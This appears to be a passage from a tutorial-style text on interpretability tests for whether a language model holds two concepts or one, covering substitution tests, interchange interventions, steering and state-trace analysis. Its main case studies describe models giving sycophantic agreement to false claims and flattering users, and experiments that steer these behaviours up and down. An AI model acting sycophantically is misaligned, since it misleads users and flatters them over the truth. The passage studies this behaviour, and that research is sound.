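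Detection reveals little about the number of features, because a single entry that is active on every compliment detects both flattery and praise. Separation is more useful, because an entry has only one set of activating inputs and cannot match two different concepts exactly. But separation depends on the data. If every shiny tube in the data is an aeroplane, an entry for shiny tubes separates the aeroplanes perfectly. Approximation can reveal the difference if the error measure gives some weight to shiny tubes that are not aeroplanes.

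Treating concepts as sets also departs from the attitude criterion, because it always counts two concepts as one if they apply to exactly the same inputs. It still distinguishes sentences about Hesperus from sentences about Phosphorus, because the inputs contain different names.

One concept may also need several entries. In a standard sparse autoencoder, each entry is active on one side of a flat boundary, so a single entry can separate a concept only if a flat boundary divides that concept from everything else. In a two-dimensional simulation, Zhang and colleagues placed one concept in the middle of several others. The best single entry had an F1 score of 0.405, and seven entries together scored 0.887 (F1 combines missed inputs and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). Each of the seven entries marked one edge of the same region, so counting them as seven concepts would be a mistake.

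The mismatch between entries and human concepts was also large in a real model. Zhang and colleagues examined 36 dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, using tokens labelled by their first letters. For each letter, they took the most specific entry that was active on at least 70% of the tokens starting with that letter. This entry closely matched the letter in only 5% of cases. The one for "b" was also active on "getBean" and "listBox", and seemed to represent something more like "b near the start". When one label was a special case of another, as "wa" is of "w", the same entry was selected for both 39% of the time.

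Absorption also looked messier than the "stone" example suggests. In one dictionary, the entry for "s" missed 682 tokens that begin with that letter. An entry for the fragment "st" was active on 306 of them, but also on "estanding", which does not begin with "s". The two entries overlapped, but neither was a special case of the other.

The relationship between the entries for a general concept and a special case also depended on how many entries the dictionary used at once. As that number grew, the general entry became more likely to be active whenever the specific one was, with the probability rising from 0.41 to 0.91 and then to 0.99. At first the specific entry absorbed part of the general one, then it became a special case of the general entry, and finally single entries took on several meanings. All the dictionaries described the same model, so these changes cannot reflect differences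 in the model's concepts.

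## Testing by substitution: does swapping one for the other change anything?

A substitution test exchanges one item for the other and checks whether the output changes, whereas comparing directions or dictionary entries leaves the network as it was. The idea goes back at least to Leibniz. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) quotes him as writing, around 1679, that terms are the same if we can replace either with the other without altering the truth of any statement. With a language model, we can exchange two terms in the input or two components of the activations.

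### Contexts in which a swap should matter

Leibniz's rule works for most sentences. Superman is Clark Kent, so if Superman is allergic to kryptonite, Clark Kent is too. Heck's *Intuition and the Substitution Argument* adds that if you took kryptonite into the newspaper office where Clark works, he would soon feel ill. But Superman's enemy Lex Luthor knows only that Superman is allergic, so he often tries to expose Superman to kryptonite but doesn't hide any in Clark's desk.

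Exchanging two names for the same thing cannot make a true sentence false in a transparent context, such as "___ is allergic to kryptonite", but it apparently can in an opaque context, such as "Luthor knows that ___ is allergic to kryptonite". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Problem* gives a similar example. Lois Lane believes that Superman can fly but doesn't know that her coworker Clark Kent is Superman, so it is natural to say that she doesn't believe Clark can fly. Millians may dispute that judgement, but the test requires only that competent speakers tend to make it.

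A competent model's answers should therefore change with the swap in an opaque context but not in a transparent one. An experimenter can test this by writing a story in which Lois does not know Clark's secret, then asking the model four questions. The probabilities here are invented.

| Question | Natural answer | Model's probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Can Superman fly? | Yes | 0.95 |
| Can Clark Kent fly? | Yes | 0.90 |
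| Does Lois believe that Superman can fly? | Yes | 0.93 |
| Does Lois believe that Clark Kent can fly? | No | 0.20 |

The swap lowers the probability by 0.05 in the transparent context and by 0.73 in the opaque one. The difference, 0.68, measures the model's sensitivity to the opaque context. Subtracting removes any effect the names have in both contexts, such as a weaker association between "Clark Kent" and flying.

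A model that answers yes to all four questions may have merged the two names, or it may have failed to track what Lois knows. A model that answers no to both questions about Clark has probably failed to connect the names. A model could also get the right answers by matching words if the story contains the sentence "Lois believes that Superman can fly". The experimenter can guard against this by asking about "the man in the red cape" instead, and by adding a version in which Lois learns the secret, so that the correct answer to the last question becomes yes.

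If a model has learned that Superman is Clark Kent and still correctly answers questions about what Lois believes, it must preserve some difference between the two names through to its output. But the model may have a single concept of Superman and a record of which name Lois would recognise, even though Lois herself thinks of him in two ways.

### Language models and opaque contexts

*Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (Wu, Merrill and colleagues, 2022) tested GPT-2-XL and BERT-large on pairs of sentences that differed only in how they referred to something. "He speaks Lao" is equivalent to "He speaks the official language of Laos", but "She wants to meet Yuri Gagarin" is not equivalent to "She wants to meet the first person in space", because she may not know that they are the same person. The experiment included only expressions that the model could connect when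 prompted. Wu and colleagues then trained a probe to predict from the activations whether the sentences in each pair were equivalent.

The probe was always right about simple sentences, but it could have succeeded just by detecting verbs such as "wants". Wu and colleagues therefore joined a clause containing such a verb to one without, as in "He speaks Lao and she wants to meet Yuri Gagarin", and changed the expression in only one of the clauses. The probe's accuracy fell to 50.4% for GPT-2 and 51.0% for BERT, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

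Part of the difficulty may be that a phrase's meaning depends on its context. Wu and colleagues also trained new models on an artificial language of logical formulas. When each symbol had a fixed meaning, a probe on a model built like GPT-2 was 98.8% accurate at telling whether two formulas were equivalent. Accuracy fell to 79.9% when one part of a formula could reverse the meaning of symbols elsewhere in it.

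The sentence pairs are an imperfect test of distinctness, because each replaces a name with a description. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) summarises Bertrand Russell's theory that a phrase such as "the present King of France" gets its meaning from the logical form of the whole sentence. If Russell is right, replacing "Yuri Gagarin" with "the first person in space" changes the sentence's logical form as well as one of its terms. A model could react to the change in form without having two concepts of Gagarin.

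GPT-2 and BERT are also much weaker than later models, though some later models made related mistakes. In informal tests for *Reinterpreting 'the Company a Word Keeps'* (2024), models including GPT-4 and Llama 3 concluded that Devon knew that Olga was a student. Devon knew only that if Olga was a client, she was a student. The conclusion would follow only if he also knew that she was a client.

Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT* (2025) reports a larger study that asked 24 models, including GPT-4o, 13,000 questions. The most recent models were more than 90% reliable at telling true statements from false ones, but had trouble distinguishing true from false beliefs in sentences that began with "I believe that". The study did not test swapping one name for another name of the same thing. But a model that replaces what someone believes with what is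 true will also misreport what Lois believes about Clark Kent, even if it has separate concepts of Superman and Clark Kent.

*Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength* (2026) notes that evaluations of language models had not explicitly contrasted understanding what an expression means with working out what it refers to. It observes that most existing tests of how models combine meanings largely require translating ordinary language into a formal one. A model could do that without identifying what any of the words refer to, so these tests give little indication of whether it would treat two names for the same thing as interchangeable.

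### Exchanging two components of the activations

Swapping words affects everything that the network computes from them. We can intervene more narrowly by leaving the input alone and exchanging two components of the activations. Let u and v be the directions of two features, at right angles and each of length 1. If the activations h have the components a = u·h and b = v·h, exchanging them gives

h′ = h − (a − b)(u − v).

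The component along u is now b, the component along v is now a, and everything at right angles to both stays the same.

A standard measure of the change in the output is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If P is the model's distribution over next words before the exchange and Q is its distribution afterwards, then

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log₂(P(y) / Q(y)),

where the sum runs over all possible next words y. This is the average extra surprisal, in bits, for someone who expects Q when the words actually follow P. It is zero only if the distributions are identical. If P gives "yes" and "no" a probability of 0.5 each, and Q gives them 0.25 and 0.75, the divergence is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.58) = 0.21 bits.

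Two features are intersubstitutable over a set of inputs X, within a tolerance ε, if swapping their components gives a divergence below ε for every input in X.

We can apply this test to the toy networks using the input (1, 0), a true claim that the user rejects. Network B stores and outputs (1, 0) before the exchange and (0, 1) after it. Network C stores the same values as B but outputs their average, (0.5, 0.5), both times. C therefore stores two features but uses them as one. Network A stores a single number, so it has nothing to exchange.

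Suppose B outputs "true" for a claim with probability 0.9 when f is 1 and 0.1 when f is 0. The exchange then changes B's output distribution by a divergence of 0.9 log₂ 9 + 0.1 log₂(1/9), or 2.54 bits.

The result depends on which inputs X contains. On (0, 0) and (1, 1) the two stored values are equal, so swapping them changes nothing, even in B. If X contains only such inputs, B's features are intersubstitutable. If one input in a hundred is (1, 0) and the rest are (0, 0) or (1, 1), B's average divergence is only about 0.025 bits. The definition therefore requires any change to be small on every input, not just on average.

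The tolerance can also prevent the test from giving a definite count of features. Suppose an output is a weighted sum of the components along u, v and w, with weights of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. If two components differ by 1, exchanging them changes the output by 0.1 for u and v, 0.1 for v and w, and 0.2 for u and w. With a tolerance of 0.15, u is interchangeable with v, and v with w, but u is not interchangeable with w, so we can't sort the three into groups of equivalent features.

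The layer matters because a network may use a component in one layer and not use it in later ones. Suppose a network copies p to another direction at layer 5 and uses only the copy after that. Exchanging the original p with q at layer 4 can change the output, but at layer 6 the change to p has no effect on the output.

The two components should also have similar ranges. If the flattery feature usually varies from 0 to 10 and the praise feature from 0 to 1, exchanging the raw numbers can give each feature a value it rarely takes. The output might change for that reason alone. This problem is smaller if each component is expressed in standard deviations from its own average before the exchange.

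### Comparing the network with an algorithm

A swap within one run can only rearrange the values already there. An interchange intervention brings in a value from another run, which lets researchers test a more detailed hypothesis about how the network works. They write the hypothesis as a small algorithm and check whether changing the algorithm has the same effect as changing the network. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out the theory behind this method, and *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, applies it in roughly these steps:

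1. Write an algorithm with a variable for each concept.
2. Choose an alignment, which assigns each variable to a part of the network, such as a direction.
3. Run the algorithm on one input, but set one variable to the value it would have on another input. Record the output.
4. Run the network on the same input, and replace the part aligned with that variable by its value from a run on the other input.
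5. Compare the two outputs, then repeat with other pairs of inputs.

If the outputs always match, the algorithm is an abstraction of the network under that alignment. The proportion of matches is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

For example, take an algorithm with the variables P = p and Q = q that outputs f = P and g = Q. Running it on (0, 0) with P set to its value on (1, 1) gives (1, 0). Earlier, network B gave the same output under this intervention, but network C did not. Over all sixteen ordered pairs of inputs, B scores 100% and C scores 50%.

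The intervention distinguishes B from C, even though neither (0, 0) nor (1, 1) is a separating input, because it takes p from one run and q from the other. It can therefore reveal a difference that a swap within a single run would miss. But the network might never reach such a combination by itself, in which case we may learn little from its response about how it handles ordinary inputs.

A perfect score does not determine how many variables there are. Network C perfectly matches an algorithm with two variables that outputs their average. It also perfectly matches one with the single variable S = (p + q)/2, if we align S with the direction that carries the sum of the stored numbers. Both descriptions are accurate, but the one with two variables also includes a distinction that C stores and does not use.

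The score also depends on which interventions the researcher tries. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the theory does not specify them. The theory also does not supply the alignment, so researchers often have to search for it. In distributed alignment search, they train a rotation of the activation space to make the interventions match the algorithm as often as possible. Limiting the search to rotations matters because unrestricted maps would make the test too easy to pass. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, credits this technique with making such tests practical for large language models, and describes the accuracy as a graded measure of how faithfully an algorithm represents a network. Researchers still have to decide whether an accuracy of, say, 85% is high enough, just as they have to choose ε.

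### Swapping objects and swapping roles

Song, Paperno and Gatt (2026), in *Who Is Left of Whom?*, used substitutions in the input and the activations to study questions such as "Is the blue square to the left or right of the green triangle?" The blue square is the target, the object the question asks the model to locate, and the green triangle is the reference. The correct answer reverses if the two objects swap places in the scene, or if they swap roles in the question while the scene stays the same.

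Song and colleagues tested ten vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. They gave each model either an image of a scene or a written description of it. They also gave the descriptions to the language models from which the vision-language models had been built. A model counted as consistent on a pair of questions only if it answered both correctly.

The table gives some results, in percent, on What'sUp, a set of controlled photographs. The third column is the accuracy squared, which is roughly how often the model would get both answers right if its errors were independent.

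| Model and input | Accuracy | Accuracy squared | Consistent when roles reverse | Consistent when objects swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral, image | 88.9 | 78.9 | 81.0 | 78.3 |
| Pixtral, image | 84.5 | 71.4 | 72.9 | 70.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, description | 70.4 | 49.5 | 42.8 | 41.9 |
| Pixtral's language model, description | 72.6 | 52.6 | 46.5 | 45.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B's language model, description | 52.9 | 27.9 | 7.6 | 7.5 |

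Song and colleagues stress that high accuracy can hide inconsistency. In the two image rows, though, consistency is about what independent errors would produce. In the other three rows, the models were consistent less often than that, which suggests that they tended to repeat an answer when it should have changed. On synthetic scenes, the Vicuna language models behind several versions of LLaVA nearly always answered "left" or "above", and scored 50% on accuracy and 0% on both kinds of consistency.

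Song and colleagues patched activations in LLaVA-1.6-Mistral, InternVL3.5-8B and Pixtral to find where the models process the relevant information. They used pairs of inputs for which the model favoured the right answer both times, and copied activations from the original run into the run with the swap. When the objects had changed places, copying the scene's activations in the early to middle layers restored the original answer. Copying activations from the objects' names in the question worked in the middle layers, and copying from the last token worked in the late layers. An experimenter who patched only the scene in a late layer might wrongly conclude that the models ignored where the objects were.

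Patches to the scene had almost no effect when the objects had swapped roles. This is bound to happen, because the models process their input in order and the scene comes before the question.

Song and colleagues then looked for directions that represent position. They took the activations at each object's name in the question, subtracted the average for objects with the same colour and shape, and averaged the remainders separately for each position, such as left or right. Subtracting the left average from the right average and adding the result to the activations at a left-hand object's name should make the model treat that object as if it were on the right. They did this for one object and the opposite for the other, without changing the input. The table gives the percentage of answers that changed as predicted at the most effective layer.

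| Input | LLaVA | InternVL | Pixtral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-language model, image | 75.0 | 93.8 | 87.5 |
| Vision-language model, description | 53.6 | 87.0 | 82.3 |
| Its language model, description | 47.4 | 65.1 | 46.4 |

Random directions of the same length, averages computed from shuffled position labels, and directions for the wrong axis all had much weaker effects. These controls make it unlikely that the answers reversed simply because the disturbance was large.

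To find a direction for roles, Song and colleagues compared an object's activations when it was the target with its activations when it was the reference. They averaged over two phrasings, one naming the target first and the other naming the reference first, so that word order would not determine the result. Weakening the roles along this direction reduced the models' preference for the right answer more than doing the same along random directions at right angles to it. Although the direction came from synthetic scenes, strengthening the roles along it made the models more consistent under role reversal on part of What'sUp, with gains of 0.5 to 8.8 percentage points across all nine combinations of model and input.

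In seven of the nine cases, strengthening the roles also made the models more consistent when the objects swapped places. A model needs to know which object is the target to answer either question, so this improvement does not show whether the intervention left the representation of position unchanged.

It is impossible to tell from the answers alone whether the shapes' positions or their roles have changed. Let d be 1 if the square is to the right of the triangle and −1 if it is to the left, and let r be 1 if the square is the target and −1 if it is the reference. The correct answer is "right" when d × r is 1 and "left" when it is −1, so reversing d has the same effect on the answer as reversing r.

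Reversing both position and roles leaves the answer unchanged. If the model combines them as two separate variables, steering both together should therefore restore the original answer. If both interventions instead push a single variable towards the opposite answer, steering both should push it further that way. Song and colleagues do not report steering both together, or whether steering along one direction changes the information carried by the other.

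### Does the experiment separate reference from sense?

In *Frege in the (Residual) Stream*, a talk on these results, Paperno (2026) interprets them in Frege's terms. He describes the position representation as a property of the referent, because it changes when the scene changes but not when the roles do. He argues that the role direction behaves like a component of sense, because it changes with the description but not with the scene. Since his team could decode and steer each of them separately, he concludes that the experiment tests Frege's separation of sense and reference and gets a result.

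However, Frege used a different kind of substitution to make the distinction. As Paperno explains earlier in the talk, "The morning star circles the Sun" and "The evening star circles the Sun" must have the same truth value, even though their senses differ. If the square is to the left of the triangle, the triangle is not to the left of the square, so reversing the roles makes a true sentence false. Each name still refers to the same object and presents it in the same way, but the sentence makes a different claim about the objects. A better comparison would be between "The square is to the left of the triangle" and "The triangle is to the right of the square", which must have the same truth value although they have different targets.

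Position can be part of how an expression presents an object, as well as part of what the expression refers to. "The morning star" and "the evening star" present Venus by when and where it appears in the sky, and "the object on the left" picks something out by its position alone. Song and colleagues also subtracted the average for each colour and shape, so their position directions are designed to represent where an object is, not which object it is.

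The experiment better supports a narrower claim, that these models have one direction that affects the location they assign to an object and another that affects its role in the question. A test of sense and reference would have to keep the object the same while changing how it is presented. Paperno proposes such an experiment, in which a model would complete the sentence "The blue square is to the right of" in scenes where the answer is always the same red circle in the same position. Only a third object would change, so that "the circle" would be enough to identify the target in some scenes and "the red circle" would be needed in others. Researchers could then compare the layers at which the model identifies the object and selects the description.

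Paperno also asks whether a model might use one direction for both how near something is and how prominent it is in the conversation, since "this" and "that" can indicate either. To help find out, he suggests steering an object's position in a text that has nothing to do with space, to see whether the model's choice between "this" and "that" changes, and then trying the converse. But the directions from the spatial study represent left, right, above and below, so this experiment would first need a direction for distance.

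## Testing by selective change: can one be altered while the other stays?

A test of selective change alters one feature and checks whether the behaviour linked to the other stays the same, whereas exchanging two components of the activations changes both at once. If a developer can make a model agree less with false claims without making it agree less with true ones, the two kinds of agreement probably depend on different variables.

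### Changing each one in turn

The experimenter needs a direction for each feature and a measure of each behaviour. They steer along the first direction, or remove it from the activations, and measure both behaviours. Then they do the same with the second direction.

Suppose that steering along a flattery direction raises the rate of flattering replies by 30 percentage points and the rate of sincere praise by 1 point. This is weak evidence of two features, because both behaviours may depend on one variable and flattery may be easier to change. The evidence is stronger if steering along a praise direction also raises sincere praise by 30 points and flattery by only 1. Psychologists call the two results together a double dissociation. A classic case is a pair of patients with brain damage, one of whom has lost ability A but kept B, while the other shows the reverse. *Separate Modifiability,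 Mental Modules, and the Use of Pure and Composite Measures* (Sternberg, 2001) treats mental processes as distinct modules if each can be changed separately.

In the toy network B, adding 0.5 to the stored p raises the output f by 0.5 and leaves g unchanged, while adding 0.5 to q raises g by 0.5 and leaves f unchanged. In network C, adding 0.5 to either number raises both outputs by 0.25. C therefore fails the test, although it stores p and q separately.

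### Two kinds of agreement and one of praise

Researchers have applied this test most thoroughly to sycophancy, a word that covers both agreeing with users too readily and flattering them. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, asked whether these behaviours can change separately. Let c be the user's claim, y the model's answer and y* the correct answer. They define three behaviours:

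- **Sycophantic agreement:** the model repeats a false claim, so y = c but c ≠ y*.
- **Genuine agreement:** the model repeats a true claim, so y = c = y*.
- **Sycophantic praise:** the reply contains exaggerated praise of the user, whether or not the claim is true.

If a user says that 18 − 12 is 5, and the model calls the user brilliant and answers 5, the reply counts as both sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise. The experiment has no category for sincere praise because there is no correct answer about when someone deserves praise. The users in the prompts introduce themselves as professors so that calling them brilliant over a simple subtraction could only be flattery.

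Vennemeyer and colleagues used 8,000 arithmetic examples and eight sets of factual statements, each with about 4,000 examples, on subjects such as cities and Spanish vocabulary. They varied the truth of the claim and the presence of praise independently. To exclude questions the model might get wrong through ignorance, they kept a question only if the model, when asked neutrally, gave the correct answer at least 2.7 times the probability of the next best one and produced it in at least 80% of 50 attempts.

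For each behaviour, they calculated a direction w as the difference in average activations at the end of replies with and without it. They checked the directions using the AUC, the probability that a random reply with the behaviour scores higher along the direction than a random reply without it. Guessing gives 0.5. In Qwen3-30B, the early layers separated agreement from disagreement but mostly did not separate the two kinds of agreement. By layers 20 to 30, the AUC for each kind was above 0.97. The cosine between their directions was about 0.99 in the early layers and 0.07 at layer 25, then rose somewhat from layer 30. The praise direction stayed nearly orthogonal to both. Four other models showed a similar pattern.

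Because near-orthogonality is weak evidence on its own, Vennemeyer and colleagues also steered three of the models. They added a multiple of w to the activations, one layer at a time, and measured all three behaviours. Their selectivity ratio is

selectivity = (change in the target behaviour) / max(1, largest change in another behaviour),

with both changes in percentage points and without their signs. The 1 in the denominator prevents a tiny side effect from producing a huge ratio. If the target changes by 12 points and nothing else changes by more than 0.1, the ratio is 12 rather than 120. They counted a layer as selective if the target changed by at least 3 points and the ratio was at least 3.

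The table gives the average changes across all layers.

| Model | Steered behaviour | Change in it (points) | Largest change in another (points) | Selective layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.63 | 1.02 | 54% |
| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.67 | 0.40 | 31% |
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic praise | 9.34 | 0.42 | 35% |
| Qwen3-4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.40 | 1.51 | 25% |
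| Qwen3-4B | Genuine agreement | 4.13 | 0.24 | 17% |
| Qwen3-4B | Sycophantic praise | 3.86 | 0.00 | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.09 | 0.55 | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Genuine agreement | 7.55 | 2.20 | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic praise | 38.75 | 7.89 | 63% |

The side effects were much smaller than the intended effects in every row, although steering praise in Llama also changed another behaviour by almost 8 points. The praise measure was narrower than the definition suggests, because the model had to complete a sentence beginning "you are" with an adjective, and a classifier scored the result.

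Vennemeyer and colleagues also found that, in the later layers, removing the directions for one behaviour reduced its AUC to about chance but left the other behaviours readable. When they removed the directions for two behaviours and steered along what remained of the third behaviour's direction, the third behaviour still changed selectively.

For a more natural test, they steered Qwen3-30B in conversations where a user keeps pressing a false assumption for several turns. Steering towards sycophantic agreement made the model stop challenging the assumption 0.26 turns earlier on average, compared with 0.02 turns for genuine agreement. However, the two directions had similar effects on how often the model changed its position, adding 0.14 and 0.10 reversals per conversation.

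### A double dissociation from one variable

Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, argue that the usual inference from dissociations is flawed, partly because a single process can produce both single and double dissociations. To see how, let one variable s drive two behaviours:

f = min(2s, 1) and g = max(2s − 1, 0).

| s | f | g |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
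| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.8 |

Moving s from 0.2 to 0.4 raises only f, and moving s from 0.7 to 0.9 raises only g, in both cases from 0.4 to 0.8. This perfect double dissociation arises only because f reaches its ceiling at the point where g starts to rise from its floor.

A single tendency to agree with users could also produce selective changes in two behaviours, accepting true claims and accepting false ones. Suppose that when this tendency, s, is 0.5, the model accepts every true claim and no false ones. Raising s makes it accept some false claims, and lowering s makes it reject some true ones, so each change affects only one behaviour.

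In Vennemeyer and colleagues' main experiment, half the claims were true and the model knew all the answers, so before steering, genuine agreement was at its maximum of about 50% of replies and sycophantic agreement was close to zero. They therefore steered sycophantic agreement upwards and genuine agreement downwards. We would expect little cross-effect even if both directions acted on a single tendency to agree, because genuine agreement had no room to rise and sycophantic agreement had almost no room to fall. The low cosine between the two directions at layer 25 is some evidence against a single tendency, but different directions in one layer can affect the same variable in a later one.

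The evidence that praise is separate from sycophantic agreement is stronger, because the experiment steered both upwards from the same starting point. Suppose one intervention raises behaviour f but not g, and another raises g but not f. If both interventions worked by raising a single variable s, and neither behaviour ever falls as s rises, the intervention that raised s more would increase both behaviours at least as much as the other. Raising one variable therefore cannot produce both results.

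### State-trace analysis

The psychologist Donald Bamber generalised this reasoning in 1979 in a method called state-trace analysis. The experimenter plots one behaviour against the other, with one point for each experimental condition. If both behaviours depend only on s, and neither ever falls as s rises, then any two conditions i and j must satisfy

(fᵢ − fⱼ)(gᵢ − gⱼ) ≥ 0.

In other words, f and g never move in opposite directions, and all the points lie on one monotone curve. In the example, the curve runs along the bottom of the graph from (0, 0) to (1, 0), then straight up to (1, 1). The double dissociation is still there, but the plot provides no evidence of a second variable.

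In Network B, by contrast, f can fall while g rises. Setting its stored p and q to 0.8 and 0.4 gives f = 0.8 and g = 0.4, and swapping the two values gives f = 0.4 and g = 0.8. The product of the differences in f and g is 0.4 × (−0.4) = −0.16, which is negative, so no rising curve passes through both points.

The curve could also slope downwards throughout, if one behaviour fell whenever s rose. A single variable with monotone effects cannot make two behaviours rise together between some conditions and move in opposite directions between others. Dunn and Kirsner call this pattern a reversed association.

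Vennemeyer and colleagues also steered Qwen3-30B on a harder set of questions about common misconceptions, and their results allow a rough state-trace analysis. They did not exclude questions the model might not know, so both kinds of agreement had room to rise or fall. The table gives the percentage of each kind.

| Steering | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8 | 6.2 |
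| Sycophantic agreement, down | 45.3 | 6.0 |
| Sycophantic agreement, up | 52.7 | 6.3 |
| Genuine agreement, down | 49.6 | 5.3 |
| Genuine agreement, up | 50.7 | 9.1 |

Steering towards genuine agreement raised the rates of both genuine and sycophantic agreement compared with no steering. But steering towards sycophantic agreement instead of genuine agreement made the sycophantic rate 2.0 points higher and the genuine rate 2.8 points lower. Because this is a reversed association, it is better evidence against a single tendency to agree than the larger effects in the main experiment. The evidence is still modest, because with 2,451 questions a rate near 50% has a standard error of about one point, so chance could account for much of the 2-point difference.

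State-trace analysis assumes that each behaviour depends monotonically on a single variable s. Suppose the two behaviours are f = s and g = 4s(1 − s). When s rises from 0.5 to 0.8, f rises from 0.5 to 0.8 but g falls from 1 to 0.64, so the curve of g against f turns back even though there is only one variable. Steering can cause this problem because a strong enough push makes a model's text incoherent, so the rate of a behaviour may rise with steering strength and then fall. Experimenters should avoid steering strengths that damage the text.

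The method also assumes that every intervention affects the behaviours only through s. If one condition uses a different prompt, or if steering changes the style of the replies, f and g may shift for another reason. Random error can also move a point off the curve, so the experimenter needs a statistical test. Dunn and Kalish's *State-Trace Analysis* has chapters on statistical methods and on binary outcomes, such as whether a reply is sycophantic.

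A monotone curve does not prove that there is only one variable. If every condition in network B raised p and q by the same amount, the points would lie on a straight line. A reversed association does not show that each behaviour has its own variable, because it can also occur when both variables affect both behaviours. For example, if f = p + 0.5q and g = 0.5p + q, raising p from 0 to 1 gives the point (1, 0.5), and raising q instead gives (0.5, 1), so the association reverses.

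### The answer can differ between models

Sycophantic agreement may consist of several behaviours. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, distinguished giving in on facts from giving in on opinions. In the factual case, a model corrects a false claim and then accepts it when the user objects. In the opinion case, it takes a neutral position and then adopts the user's view as its own.

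Baez and colleagues wrote 3,000 conversations of each kind with the help of another model. The user always objected with one of ten stock phrases, such as "No, that's not true." They collected replies from Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B, and a third model judged which replies were sycophantic. A human agreed with its labels on 88% of a sample. For each type of sycophancy, the researchers kept 500 sycophantic and 500 non-sycophantic examples from each model.

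They then trained a probe and calculated a steering direction on each type, and tested both on the other type. The last two columns show how many percentage points the sycophancy rate changed across the steering strengths they tried.

| Model and type tested | AUC, probe for same type | AUC, probe for other type | Change, same type's direction | Change, other type's direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
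| Gemma, factual | 0.98 | 0.87 | 68 | 64 |
| Gemma, opinion | 0.93 | 0.91 | 80 | 82 |
| Llama, factual | 0.91 | 0.70 | 22 | 11 |
| Llama, opinion | 0.92 | 0.61 | 59 | 19 |

In Gemma, either direction worked almost equally well for both types of sycophancy, and the cosine between the two directions was 0.84. In Llama, the cosine was −0.11, and probes and directions transferred much less well between the two types. Baez and colleagues conclude that Gemma has a largely unified representation of sycophancy, while Llama's representations are more distinct.

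Llama's results are not a clean double dissociation, however, because the factual direction was hardly selective. It changed factual sycophancy by 22 points and opinion sycophancy by 19. The opinion direction was fairly selective, changing opinion sycophancy by 59 points and factual sycophancy by 11. Still, each direction changed its own type of sycophancy more than the other direction did. A single variable could produce this pattern only if the two directions moved it over different parts of its range.

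The probes may also have detected wording. A classifier given only the words of Gemma's replies had an AUC of 0.97 on factual sycophancy and 0.91 on opinion sycophancy, nearly as high as the probes. If Gemma uses the same phrases in both types of sycophancy, a probe trained on one will transfer to the other by detecting those phrases. In Llama, the word classifier scored 0.88 and 0.84, so the probes had a larger advantage.

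Even in Gemma, a probe could tell factual from opinion conversations almost perfectly, so the model had information about which kind it was in. But its tendency to give in seems to have depended on much the same direction in both.

Baez and colleagues tested whether distinguishing factual from opinion sycophancy helps to reduce both in Llama. With a single direction calculated from both types, the lowest rates they reached without damaging too many replies were 11% for factual and 14% for opinion sycophancy. With two directions, whose strengths they could set separately, the lowest rates were 9% and 7%. Some improvement is unsurprising, because two adjustable strengths allow more combinations than one.

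### Separate features with overlapping effects

Sycophancy has no agreed list of components, which makes it hard to check whether a method has found the right ones. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, avoided this problem by generating sentences with four known concepts: voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and subject area. They could also control how strongly the concepts were correlated, for example by making science sentences positive more often than other sentences.

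Researchers trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on the activations of two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. The dictionary features looked well separated by standard measures of correlation. Most features responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread over many features. A probe needed at least ten of them before adding more made little difference.

Mueller and colleagues then steered the feature that seemed to have the most influence on each concept, setting it to five times its maximum in the training data. They used probes on the final layer to measure how much the log-odds of every concept changed. Their measure of selectivity is

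selectivity = (change in the intended concept) / (sum of the changes in the other concepts),

where all changes count as positive. It is stricter than Vennemeyer and colleagues' ratio, which counts only the largest side effect. The average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.62 across models and autoencoders. A value of 0.25 means that the side effects added up to four times the intended effect. The most selective feature reached 2.74, but most features affected several concepts. Correlations in the autoencoders' training data were not the main cause, because the side effects were widespread even when the correlations were low.

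Mueller and colleagues also steered two features at once. The sum of the changes from steering each feature alone predicted the combined change almost exactly, with an R² between 0.93 and 1.00 (1 would be a perfect prediction). They take this as evidence that the features act on disjoint subspaces, parts of the activation space that do not overlap.

Disjoint features can still have side effects because later layers may read one concept from several of them. Let u and v be two features at right angles, and suppose the model calculates

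tense = 1.0u + 0.4v and sentiment = 0.3u + 1.0v.

Raising u by 1 changes tense by 1.0 and sentiment by 0.3. Raising v by 1 changes tense by 0.4 and sentiment by 1.0. Raising both changes tense by 1.4 and sentiment by 1.3, which is the sum of the separate effects. The features are separate and do not interact, but neither is selective. Two combinations of them are selective here: u − 0.3v changes only tense, and v − 0.4u changes only sentiment. Side effects from two particular directions therefore do not show that a model has merged two concepts.

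The probes on the final layer were only a stand-in for the models' output, and five times a feature's maximum is a strong intervention. But the experiment shows that well-separated features may be poor tools for changing one concept at a time. Mueller and colleagues conclude that to show two mechanisms are independent, researchers must directly measure the mechanisms' effects on the output.

### Reporting risk and taking it

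A model can describe itself as cautious and still make risky choices. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) asked whether one internal direction changes both what a model reports about itself and what it does.

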